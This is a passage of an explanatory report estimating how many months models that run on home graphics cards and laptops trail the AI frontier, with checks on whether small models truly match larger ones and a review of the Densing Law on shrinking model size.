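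| Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | 52 (4.1.1) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | about 5.4 months |

By this measure, the lag has stayed at roughly half a year since early 2025, with no clear trend, while both frontier and home models have improved greatly.

These lags are measured on the day a new home model comes out, and they grow by one month every month between releases. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which covers models up to November 2026, lists only one model ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, and the difference is tiny. Nanbeige4.3-33B has 306 points to Qwen's 303 on another scale, the Progress Index. In early December 2026, the best model for a 32 GB card is therefore still about as good as the frontier was in March, nine months ago. On any given day, the lag should be between about five and nine months, depending on how recently a good small model came out.

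Most of the lag is the wait for any open-weight model to catch up with the frontier. GLM-5.2 reached GPT-5.4's level 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, but no home machine can hold it in memory at a useful precision. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of that level about two months later. Of the 5.4 months, 3.4 were spent waiting for any open-weight model and about 2 for one that fits on the card. Epoch AI found a similar lag more generally, with the best open-weight models of any size trailing the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months.

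The lag also varies by subject. Epoch put open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity and about 7 months behind on reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. Home models will probably trail by longer on both, since they usually come after the larger open models.

The Capabilities Index gives a second check on the home machine and suggests a longer lag than the half-year in the table. Epoch scored the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which fits on a 32 GB card at 4 bits, at 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that score in April 2025, more than ten months earlier. This overstates the lag of the best home model, because the 35B model scores 37 on Artificial Analysis' index and its 27B sibling scores 42. Epoch's uncertainty range for the 35B model's score is 141.0 to 151.4, which would make the lag about 13 months at the bottom and about 3 at the top. The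 half-year figure is a central estimate, and an estimate from a single pair of models could easily be off by several months.

The scores also come from full-precision hosted models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model scores 1 to 3 points lower. On version 4.0, the frontier rose from 50 in December 2025 to 60 in late April 2026, the score that Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that rate of a little over two points a month, running a dense model at 4 bits adds about two to six weeks to the lag.

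### The best model on a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, published in May 2026, tracks the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout, instead of the latest graphics card. It compares the best open-weight models that could run on the top MacBook Pro available at each of five dates. Each model had to fit at a usable precision and write at least 5 tokens a second. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, the models scored 10 in May 2024 (Llama 3 70B), 16 in October 2024 (Qwen 2.5 72B), 14 in March 2025 (Llama 3.3 70B), 33 in October 2025 (gpt-oss-120B) and 47 in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash).

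Almost all of the improvement came from the models, since the only hardware change that mattered was an increase of about 50% in memory bandwidth, from 400 to 614 GB per second.

The fall in the series from 16 to 14 is an error, since a MacBook owner could still run Qwen 2.5 72B in March 2025. The series also leaves out a better model from Epoch's table, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. It came out on 6 March 2025 and scored 48 on the mid-2025 version of the index, while Qwen2.5 32B, a similar-sized model that does not reason before answering, scored 26. At 4 bits, QwQ-32B would have taken up under 20 GB and run well above 5 tokens a second. The true line was therefore probably already rising in early 2025, and the jump later that year was smaller than the series shows.

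That jump, from 14 to 33, came with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. The article credits the model's mixture-of-experts design, which let it run four or five times faster than the dense 70B models that had been the practical limit on a Mac, even though it was larger. Reasoning before answering probably also contributed a good part of the jump, since the three 70B-class models before it answered directly. In Artificial Analysis' tests of later models, turning reasoning on added 5 points for Qwen3.5 27B and 7 for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B.

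The jump from 33 to 47 came in April 2026, when two models appeared within two days of each other. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47, fits only in antirez's mixed build. The dense Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up 15 GB at 4 bits. The coarse rounding in antirez's build probably lowers DeepSeek's score by more than one point, so Qwen may have been the better model on an actual laptop. By spring 2026, a buyer who paid for 128 GB was getting little or no extra ability on this index over the owner of a 32 GB graphics card.

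Lag in months is a sounder measure than doubling time. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 47 five months after Gemini 3 Pro reached 48, about the same lag as the graphics card's. The article instead expresses the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with the doubling of transistor counts every two years, but a model that scores 20 is not twice as capable as one that scores 10. The doubling time also depends on the version of the index. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50 with no change in the models.

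The best model that a laptop can run has improved since May, again at about the same time as the best model for the graphics card. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek released an update of V4 Flash that scored 50 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, ten points above the original. AtomicChat's 104 GB copy of the update fits on a 128 GB machine. The frontier had reached 50 by March, so the lag was again about five months. Qwen3.8 27B matched that score on the graphics card two weeks after the update.

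Since then, models at the next level up have become too large for 128 GB machines. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* gives scores on version 5.0.2 from late November. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, and the open-weight models that score 30 or more have at least 552 billion parameters. The smallest, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 32 and is almost twice the size of V4 Flash. Even at 2 bits per parameter, it would need 138 GB. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. A 128 GB machine has an advantage over a graphics card only when developers publish strong mixture-of-experts models of up to about 300 billion parameters, and they may not keep doing so.

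The gap between 20 and 47 also makes the home machine look further behind than it did in August, when Qwen3.8 27B was 11 points below the leader on version 4.1.1. Too few older models have a version 5 score to say how many months the 27-point gap represents.

### The lag on ordinary laptops

Neither study covers machines with 16 GB or 8 GB, but their data allow a rough estimate. Epoch's table includes a model that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. It was released on 28 May 2025 and scored 42 on the mid-2025 version of the index. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 43 on 12 September 2024, so the lag was 8.5 months. That was a few months longer than the graphics card's lag at the time, but the machine cost far less.

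For late 2026, the most useful scale is the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis describes as a single scale for comparing models released years apart. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Models evaluated on different tests can then be placed on the same scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

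K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is the best model on this scale that fits on a 16 GB laptop. It would take up about 4.4 GB at 5 bits. It has 263 points, compared with 303 for Qwen3.8 27B and 261 for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which scored 43 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. The frontier passed 43 between August 2025, when GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 42, and November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. An ordinary laptop in December 2026 is therefore about 13 to 16 months behind the frontier.

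For 8 GB laptops and phones, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B first with 242 points. Gemma 4 31B, which has 254, matched GPT-5 at its low setting on version 4.0, so K2 Horizon is below GPT-5's August 2025 level and probably more than 16 months behind. This estimate is the weakest because Artificial Analysis has no results for models this small on several demanding tests, such as finding the cause of server failures and reasoning over long medical records, so their scores come from easier tests.

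| Machine | Best model | Frontier level it matches | Behind in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB graphics card | Qwen3.8 27B | March 2026 | about 9 months |
| 128 GB unified memory | Qwen3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | March 2026 | about 9 months |
| 16 GB laptop | K2 Horizon 7B | August to November 2025 | about 13 to 16 months |
| 8 GB laptop | K2 Horizon 3.7B | before August 2025 | more than 16 months |

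If the scores are right, ordinary laptops trail the expensive machines by only four to seven months of frontier progress. That is a surprisingly small gap for a model about a quarter of the size. The estimate depends on whether a 7B model that scores as well as a 35B one is really as good, which the next section examines.

### How many everyday questions home models can answer

*Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and the company Together AI, examined how often a local model would be good enough for a user, which a lag in months does not measure. It ran about a million queries through more than 20 local models and measured accuracy and power use on eight chips, some for home use and some for data centres. Half of the queries were ChatGPT prompts from real users, and almost all of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics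 and physics. The study also used 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. It counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token, so gpt-oss-120B qualified even though it needs more than 60 GB of memory.

The headline figure of 88.7% is the share of queries that at least one of the local models answered correctly. Reaching it would require a router that always sends each query to a model that will succeed. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3% correctly. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, answered 57.5% correctly, and Qwen3-4B about half.

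The perfect router also benefits from luck. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with ten answer choices, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do not guess at random, but luck probably explains part of the gap on SuperGPQA between gpt-oss-120B alone, which scored 51.5%, and the perfect router, which scored 83.6%. It may also explain why the perfect local router beat a perfect router among the leading cloud models on three of the four sets of queries, since the local router had more than 20 models to choose from and the cloud router had only a few.

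"Correct" has two meanings in the study. Reasoning and knowledge questions had reference answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, which have no single right answer, another language model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, then a leading open-weight model. For about half of the queries, then, a success means matching a strong open-weight model of mid-2025 rather than the frontier. (The researchers' summary of the study names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison instead.)

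The study's figures for the best single model each year rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. These are comparable with one another but not with the 88.7%. The trend also depends on which models represent each year. For 2024 the study used Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 19 on the index in Epoch's table, while Microsoft's 14B Phi 4, from December 2024, scored 28. A stronger model would have raised the 2024 figure and made the 2025 gain smaller.

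Intelligence per watt is a model's average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while the model answers. In the study, it rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, because accuracy rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2% to 71.3%, and power fell by a factor of 1.7, from about 290 watts to 170. The power figures come from dividing each accuracy by its intelligence per watt. Both the models and the chips changed over this period, with Nvidia's professional workstation cards used for 2023 and 2024 and Apple's M4 Max for 2025. Power affects a laptop's battery life and heat, but the measure leaves out memory, so a model can score well and still not fit on most people's machines.

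All of the queries were single-turn, meaning one question and one answer. This is the easiest case for a small model. The question is short, so the context cache stays small. The model does not have to use tools or remember earlier steps, and an error affects only one answer. In a longer task, errors accumulate, so a small difference in accuracy on single questions would become a large one. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

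Saad-Falcon and colleagues left out tasks that involve using tools, planning over many steps or reading long documents. They noted that local models were known to trail the frontier on such tasks by up to 45 percentage points. Results on single-turn queries also varied widely by type of question. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. With the perfect router, local models handled more than 90% of queries in creative fields such as arts and media, but only 68% in architecture and engineering.

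## Checking whether a small model really matches a larger one

The lags above are based on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally good. That assumption matters most for ordinary laptops, where the estimate depends on K2 Horizon 7B's total on a single scale. There is better evidence for testing a bolder claim of this kind. In August 2026, Tunguz wrote that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point above GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, too many for any home machine to hold in memory. If the two models really are equal, a single graphics card can run a model as good as one that needs a server.

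Anyone can check such a claim in seven steps:

1. Compare the two models on the same version of the index.
2. Test the compressed copy that fits on the home machine, not only the hosted model.
3. Give both models the same number of tokens per answer.
4. Include texts as long as the ones the user works with.
5. Ask factual questions without search, then with it.
6. Set long tasks that need tools.
7. Run each test several times, and compare the gap between the models with the spread between runs.

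### The same version of the index

Tunguz compared Qwen's score of 52 on version 4.1.1 with GLM-5.2's score of 51 on version 4.1, which is reported in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). On version 4.1.1, GLM-5.2 scores 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, so the small model was one point behind. A one-point gap in either direction means little, because the change of version alone raised GLM-5.2's score by about two points.

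GLM-5.2 has no total score on version 5, but it has results for six of the nine tests, which carry 60% of the weight. Using the published test weights, Qwen gets 17.3 points from those six tests and GLM-5.2 gets 15.1. (Adding the other three gives Qwen 20.0, which matches its official score and confirms the arithmetic.) GLM-5.2 would match Qwen's total if it averaged about 12% on the three missing tests, where Qwen averages about 7%. The claim that the models are roughly level therefore also holds on the newer, harder tests.

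They get there in very different ways. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* and the firm's page for Qwen3.8 27B give results for both models, each at its highest reasoning setting:

| Test | What it measures | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Computer tasks done by typing commands | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | The same, much harder | 5.6% | 1.0% |
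| AutomationBench-AA | Office work across several apps | 48.2% | 28.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects with many source files | 1391 | 1225 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Questions about long documents | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall | 17.3% | 21.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions written by experts | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 46.6% | 51.2% |
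| CritPt | Research-level physics | 5.4% | 20.9% |

The AA-Briefcase figures are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, not percentages. Qwen leads on tasks where the model uses tools or works from supplied material, while GLM-5.2 leads on recall and hard science, by a factor of four on CritPt. Averaging these results hides a difference that would matter a lot to a physicist but hardly at all to an office worker.

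### The copy that runs at home

These scores are all for hosted models. For *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, the developer Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented graphics cards to test compressed copies. The 4-bit copy (17 GB) matched the 55 GB original on GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and IFBench, which tests exact instruction-following. A 2-bit copy (10.7 GB) did noticeably worse on Terminal-Bench and wrote about a quarter more tokens on the tasks both copies solved. The 1-bit copies scored no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond. The 16 GB laptop described earlier has about 9 GB free for parameters, so only a 1-bit copy would fit.

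Other 4-bit copies may do worse. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B W4A16 AWQ GPTQ* reports that one fell from 93.3% to 85.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, though with only 30 problems each score is uncertain by about 4 points. The same copy lost only 1.2 points on the easier MATH-500. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply, uses MATH-500 only to catch copies that are nearly broken, because even 2-bit versions of Qwen3.5 did about as well on it as the originals. Checking for a match therefore requires hard questions. It also requires a recall test, which Migdał's three benchmarks do not include.

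The software that runs a model can lower its scores as much as the rounding does. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested open-weight models hosted by different companies against its own reference copy of each model. On hard reasoning questions, GLM-5.2 scored at most half as much on the worst hosts as on the reference copy, because those hosts cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. On a tool-calling test, gpt-oss-120B scored 22% on some hosts and 37% on the reference copy, because those hosts handled the call format differently. Home users choose these settings themselves and can make the same mistakes.

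### Tokens spent per answer

Qwen's high scores depend on very long answers. Tunguz noted that it had used 160 million tokens on the index, compared with a median of 43 million for models in its class. GLM-5.2 also gives long answers, using 43,000 tokens per task on version 4.1 of the index, including 37,000 for reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced closed model from OpenAI, gives a cleaner comparison because it and Qwen have token counts on the same version. The two tied at 52 in August. On version 4.3.2, which ran from September to October, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Luna 37 points with 41,000 tokens per task, and Qwen 34 points with 67,000. At its low setting, Qwen wrote 45,000 tokens per task and scored 26, so Luna led by 11 points when the two wrote similar numbers of tokens. At its medium setting, Luna scored 25 with only 4,000 tokens per task, about a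 tenth of what Qwen used for a similar score.

Most models give better answers when they generate more tokens. Epoch AI found that among the best models available from the main providers, halving the error rate typically makes a model two to six times slower. In December 2025 results from SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark that uses recent problems from public software projects, gpt-oss-120B solved nearly twice as many problems in its high-effort mode. If one model runs at a high setting and the other at a low one, the difference in their scores mostly reflects the settings.

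Home hardware generates tokens more slowly than a data centre does. At the 15 to 30 tokens a second that Willison got from his two machines, 67,000 tokens would take between 37 and 74 minutes. An RTX 5090 generating 82 tokens a second would take about 14 minutes. Running the model at low effort would cut the time by a third and the score by about a quarter.

On easy tasks, the difference in length is harmless. Tunguz gave 25 of his own tasks, such as researching startups and summarising articles, to Qwen3.8 27B, running locally, and to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and both models averaged 8.0 out of 9. Qwen used 369 tokens and took 7.2 seconds per task, while Flash used 159 tokens and took 1.1 seconds. But Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an older and weaker model, scored 7.9, so the tasks were probably too easy to distinguish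 good models from better ones. The grader was also from the same family as the cloud model.

### Long documents

Judging by benchmark scores, Qwen passes this check. On AA-LCR, where each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of documents, Qwen answered 82.0% correctly and GLM-5.2 answered 78.3%. Qwen also led 22.8% to 12.8% on a test with long medical records. It led 16.4% to 10.4% on a test built from professional PDF files, but GLM-5.2 cannot read images and worked from the extracted text alone. Qwen's ability to read images helps a user with scanned forms, but its lead on that test is not evidence of better reasoning. GLM-5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, four times Qwen's limit.

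Memory limits how much context a home machine can handle. Migdał's copies needed about 2.3 GB of context cache for every 32,000 tokens, so a 100,000-token document takes about 7 GB. Adding the 17 GB file brings the total to 24 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card but not on a 24 GB one, because other software also uses some of the card's memory. Qwen's full context would need about 18 GB of cache, which is too much even for the 32 GB card unless the software also stores the cache at lower precision. Migdał kept the cache at 16 bits throughout. Users report that compressing the cache does more harm than compressing the parameters, but he has not yet tested this.

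### Factual recall, with and without search

AA-Omniscience tests models on 3,000 factual questions that they must answer from memory. Qwen got 17.3% right, and GLM-5.2, which is 28 times larger, got 21.1%. This gap understates how much less reliable Qwen is, because Qwen also gives more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it did not get right. This works out to about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions for Qwen and 20 for GLM-5.2. Both models declined most of the rest. When Qwen answers, it is right about 42% of the time, compared with 51% for GLM-5.2.

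Recall also improves much more slowly than the index does. GLM-5.2 is the same size as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, and scored 11 points higher on version 4.1 of the index. Its recall rose only from 24.2% to 25.1%, measured on an earlier edition of AA-Omniscience. Better training evidently improved the model's reasoning and tool use without adding many facts. Small models will therefore catch up faster on a combined index that gives recall a tenth of the weight than they do on recall itself.

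The usual reply is that a small model can look things up. Tunguz argues similarly that a model with less in memory has to reason its way to the answer. If the reply is right, Qwen's weakness should disappear when it can look up the facts, and some of the results fit. In AA-Briefcase, the model has no internet connection but can search thousands of project files, and in AutomationBench-AA, it fetches what it needs from simulated business apps. Qwen won both by wide margins, so poor recall did not stop it from doing research in a closed set of documents.

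But those tests also reward skill with tools, so Qwen may have won them because it was better trained for that kind of work, and its missing facts may hardly have mattered. A direct test would ask both models the same recall questions with and without a search engine, but neither model's published results include one. SciCode comes closer to separating the two explanations. It asks models to write scientific programs and gives them the background knowledge for each step, and Qwen still trailed by 4.6 points. CritPt's physics problems require long derivations, and a search engine can find the textbook methods but not the answers. The fourfold gap there is probably mostly due to a difference in reasoning, which search would do little to close.

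Search has practical limits as well. A model has to detect that it lacks a fact before it looks it up, and Qwen gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the recall questions when it could have declined. Every page it retrieves enlarges the context cache, and a 16 GB laptop has little memory for that. A user who wants local AI for offline work cannot search the web.

### Coding agents and long tasks

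Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and security. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at every task. Qwen passed 213 of its 267 attempts, and GLM-5.2 passed 208. The compressed copy did as well as the original in Migdał's runs, so on this test a home machine can run a model that matches one 28 times the size.

Both models failed almost every attempt at the harder edition, Terminal-Bench 4.1. It has 66 tasks, and in 198 attempts Qwen succeeded 11 times and GLM-5.2 twice. Qwen also passed one of 210 attempts at a set of scientific research tasks done in a terminal. When two models fail almost everything, similar scores are only weak evidence that they match, so a parity check needs tasks that at least one of them can usually do.

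AA-Briefcase tests the longest work. Each scenario simulates a business project that lasts several weeks, and a model may take up to 500 turns on a single task. But each task starts afresh, and for some later tasks the model receives standard files instead of its own earlier work. An early mistake therefore can't affect later tasks, as it might in a real project, so Qwen may lose its lead on a job where mistakes build up.

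### Repeated runs

The models differ by only five passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which could easily be luck. The 3.8-point recall gap is unlikely to be, because with 3,000 questions chance would rarely produce a gap above 2 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, and reports a margin of error. A careful home user could follow the procedure in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, which repeats each test 3 to 25 times, calculates a 95% confidence interval, and counts a copy as equal to the reference only if the interval includes the reference score.

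Averages also leave out how often a model fails at something it can do. Coding benchmarks measure this by giving a model five attempts per task. According to 0dev, a news digest, GLM-5.2 solved 62.9% of SWE-rebench tasks on a single attempt and 81.1% in at least one of five, so on at least 18% of the tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Someone who has to check every result by hand will find a model like this less useful than its average suggests. The digest didn't include a figure for Qwen3.8 27B, though the organisers planned an update on models suited to local use.

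### Whether small models are tuned to the tests

Sceptics argue that scores like Qwen's come partly from training on the benchmarks themselves. Developers of small open-weight models compete for attention on a few well-known benchmarks, and they can train on the public questions or close imitations. Epoch AI included this caution in its own graphics-card study. The commentator thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, goes further and calls benchmarks a "de facto ceiling" on how good such a model is. He was writing about GLM-5.2, so the caution applies to both models compared here. It casts more doubt on the claim that either model equals a closed one than on the claim that they match each other.

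Private questions can help show whether a model's score comes from memorised answers, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the held-out share of its index from 20% to 40%, explicitly to prevent gaming. Qwen leads GLM-5.2 on two private tests, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, and trails it on two others, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. If Qwen owed its August score to memorised answers, it should have dropped behind GLM-5.2 on the private tests. The models are almost even on the public GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The results vary with the kind of ability a test requires, and whether the questions are public seems to make little difference.

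The comparison with Luna is less favourable to Qwen. The two tied in August, but Luna was three points ahead by version 4.3.2, which had more private and more difficult tests. Some tuning could explain the gap, but so could the harder tests.

Another safeguard is to test models on new questions. SWE-rebench takes its tasks from changes that programmers made to public projects in the previous month, too recently for most models to have trained on them. AI-Radar, an Italian news site, reported results for January and February 2026. On January's 48 tasks, GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size as GLM-5.2, solved 42.1%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and fits on a 128 GB machine, solved 40.0%. On February's 57 tasks, GLM-5 solved 62.8% and Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 54.4%. GLM-5's score rose by 20 points because the tasks were different, so only scores from the same month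 are comparable. The smaller model trailed by 2 points in January and 8 in February, a modest gap for a model a ninth of the size.

Neither safeguard protects against a developer training a model on the same kind of task. AutomationBench-AA uses a private part of a larger benchmark, and training on the public part could raise a model's score on the private part without making it much better at real office work. The best protection is to test a model on one's own tasks, as Tunguz did, but with harder tasks than his.

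K2 Horizon 7B, the best model for a 16 GB laptop, has been tested much less in this way. It matches Qwen3.6 35B-A3B on the Progress Index with a fifth of the parameters. If the pattern from the larger pair holds, users should expect weaker recall, more confident wrong answers, and poorer results in hard science. For those uses, an ordinary laptop is then probably further behind the frontier than the estimated 13 to 16 months, while the estimate is closer to right for work with files and tools.

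## Estimating how fast the model size needed for a given capability shrinks

The forecast needs a rate of shrinkage measured over many models, because a single pair, such as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and K2 Horizon 7B, proves little. This rate is usually stated as a halving time, the time it takes for the model size needed for a fixed score to fall by half. If every model could shrink as fast as that pair suggests, ordinary laptops would soon catch up with the expensive machines.

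### How the Densing Law paper measures shrinkage

The best-known estimate comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, a paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. They compare every model with reference models that they built to one fixed recipe. The effective size of a model is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Capability density is then:

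density = effective size ÷ actual size

Suppose reference models score 40% at 2B, 50% at 4B and 60% at 8B. A 4B model that scores 60% has an effective size of 8B and a density of 2. If someone later releases a 2B model that also scores 60%, its density is 4. Density has doubled, so the size needed to score 60% has halved.

Training reference models at every size would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the link between size and score in two steps. First they trained six small models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the benchmark questions, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct worked answer. They then fitted this curve:

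loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Loss falls as either N or D grows.

Models this small mostly guess at random on the benchmarks, so they can't show how loss translates into a score. For the second step, the researchers took larger, well-trained open models, measured both their loss and their scores, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

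score = d + c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × (loss − l)))

Inverting both curves gives a model's effective size. One converts the model's score to a loss, and the other converts that loss to a parameter count, with the training data D fixed at one trillion tokens.

The 2024 paper applied this to 29 open-weight models, using five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (logical reasoning), MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems). Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The researchers drew a line through the record-holders:

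ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is the time in days. A came to about 0.007, and ln 2 ÷ 0.007 gives a doubling time of 99 days, or 3.3 months. (The paper also gives a more precise A of 0.0073, which makes it 95 days.)

A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. It reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to the Tsinghua University article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score would fall to about one-eleventh in a year.

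### Weak points in the estimate

The reference curve extends far beyond the models used to fit it. Gemma-2-9B has an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The method predicted the scores of two held-out models with tens of billions of parameters well, but this tests only the second curve, which predicts score from loss. The first curve, which predicts loss from size, is still an extrapolation.

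Saturated benchmarks, on which most good models score near the maximum, make the effective size less certain. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a small gain in score corresponds to a large drop in loss, so small errors in the score become large errors in the effective size. On a test where scores can run from 0 to 100%, going from 90% to 92% shifts the inferred loss about three times as far as going from 50% to 52%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that models will soon do well on the existing tests and that researchers will have to keep replacing them.

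The line also follows only the best model at each date, which suits this forecast because a laptop owner can choose the best model too. But a record score is more likely than an average one to be inflated by a lucky error, and the errors grow as scores approach the ceiling. The line fits the records with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect, but records can only rise, so a good fit to a rising line is less impressive than it would otherwise be.

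Leaked test questions could produce the same trend if more of them end up in the training text each year. To limit this, the researchers tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions, because instruction data may resemble the tests. They concede that many developers now mix such data into the first stage of training, so the problem remains, and they plan to use newly written tests. However, people at home run models with a good deal of further training, much of it in reasoning, and the law does not account for the capability this adds. They suggest that a future version should measure density by how much computation a model uses to answer.

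In a 2026 forum post titled *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, two bloggers, Benjamin and Lawrence, call the law's evidence suspicious because it rests on tiny in-house reference models and ignores obvious confounding factors. They also ask whether density has grown only because developers spend more computation on training small models. That probably explains part of the growth. The paper presenting the law notes that the first Llama learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 from 15 trillion, while the reference curve assumes one trillion throughout. The extra training makes little difference to a measurement of the past, because a 7B file takes up the same memory however long its developer trained it, but it matters more for forecasts, because nobody can keep multiplying the training text by ten every year or so.

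The rate has also changed over time. On MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found that density doubled about every 4.7 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and about every 3.1 months afterwards. They attribute the acceleration to more investment and more open models, and expect it to last as long as the investment does.

### Factual recall has hardly shrunk at all

The comparison of Qwen3.8 27B with GLM-5.2 suggested that small models catch up more slowly on facts than on skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as when a little-known university opened or what an obscure computer scientist works on. A model can't reason its way to the answers, so it has to have stored them.

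Li fitted the recall accuracy of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to the logarithm of their parameter count and their release date. Multiplying the parameters by ten added about 15 percentage points. Under the Densing Law, models of a fixed size should also have gained 1.29 points a month, but they gained 0.13 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the trend may well be zero. At 0.13 points a month, the size needed for a given level of recall would take almost three years to halve. At the top of the interval, it would take 14 months.

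Li's scoring also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so if newer models refuse more often, their scores could understate their knowledge. But Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran an earlier version of the study, which deducted a point for each wrong answer and so favoured models that refuse. The trend was flat there too, and it stayed flat when they gave each developer its own baseline. They did find that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers on file, and they reject Li's claim to have "falsified" the Densing Law, because the law is not about rare facts.

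Li's other results support the law for reasoning. Using scores that developers had published, Li estimated how much models of a fixed size gained each month on four standard tests:

| Test | What it measures | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 30 | 0.58 points |
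| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

The gain is largest on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder than the five benchmarks in the Densing Law paper. So small models have improved on more than easy, saturated tests. Some of the gain could still come from test questions leaking into the training data, because the GPQA questions are public and developers report their own scores.

A mixture-of-experts design can make a model run faster, but it doesn't avoid the limit on recall, because the model's facts still take up memory. Li found that a model's total parameters predicted its recall much better than its active parameters did (an R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

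### Training compute and price are different quantities

Model shrinkage is easy to confuse with declines in the cost of training a model and the price of using one. That cost and price have each fallen severalfold per year.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI with researchers at Google DeepMind, estimate that reaching a fixed level of capability takes about six times less of it each year. They first combine about 40 benchmarks into one capability score per model and then fit:

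capability = k × log(training compute) + b

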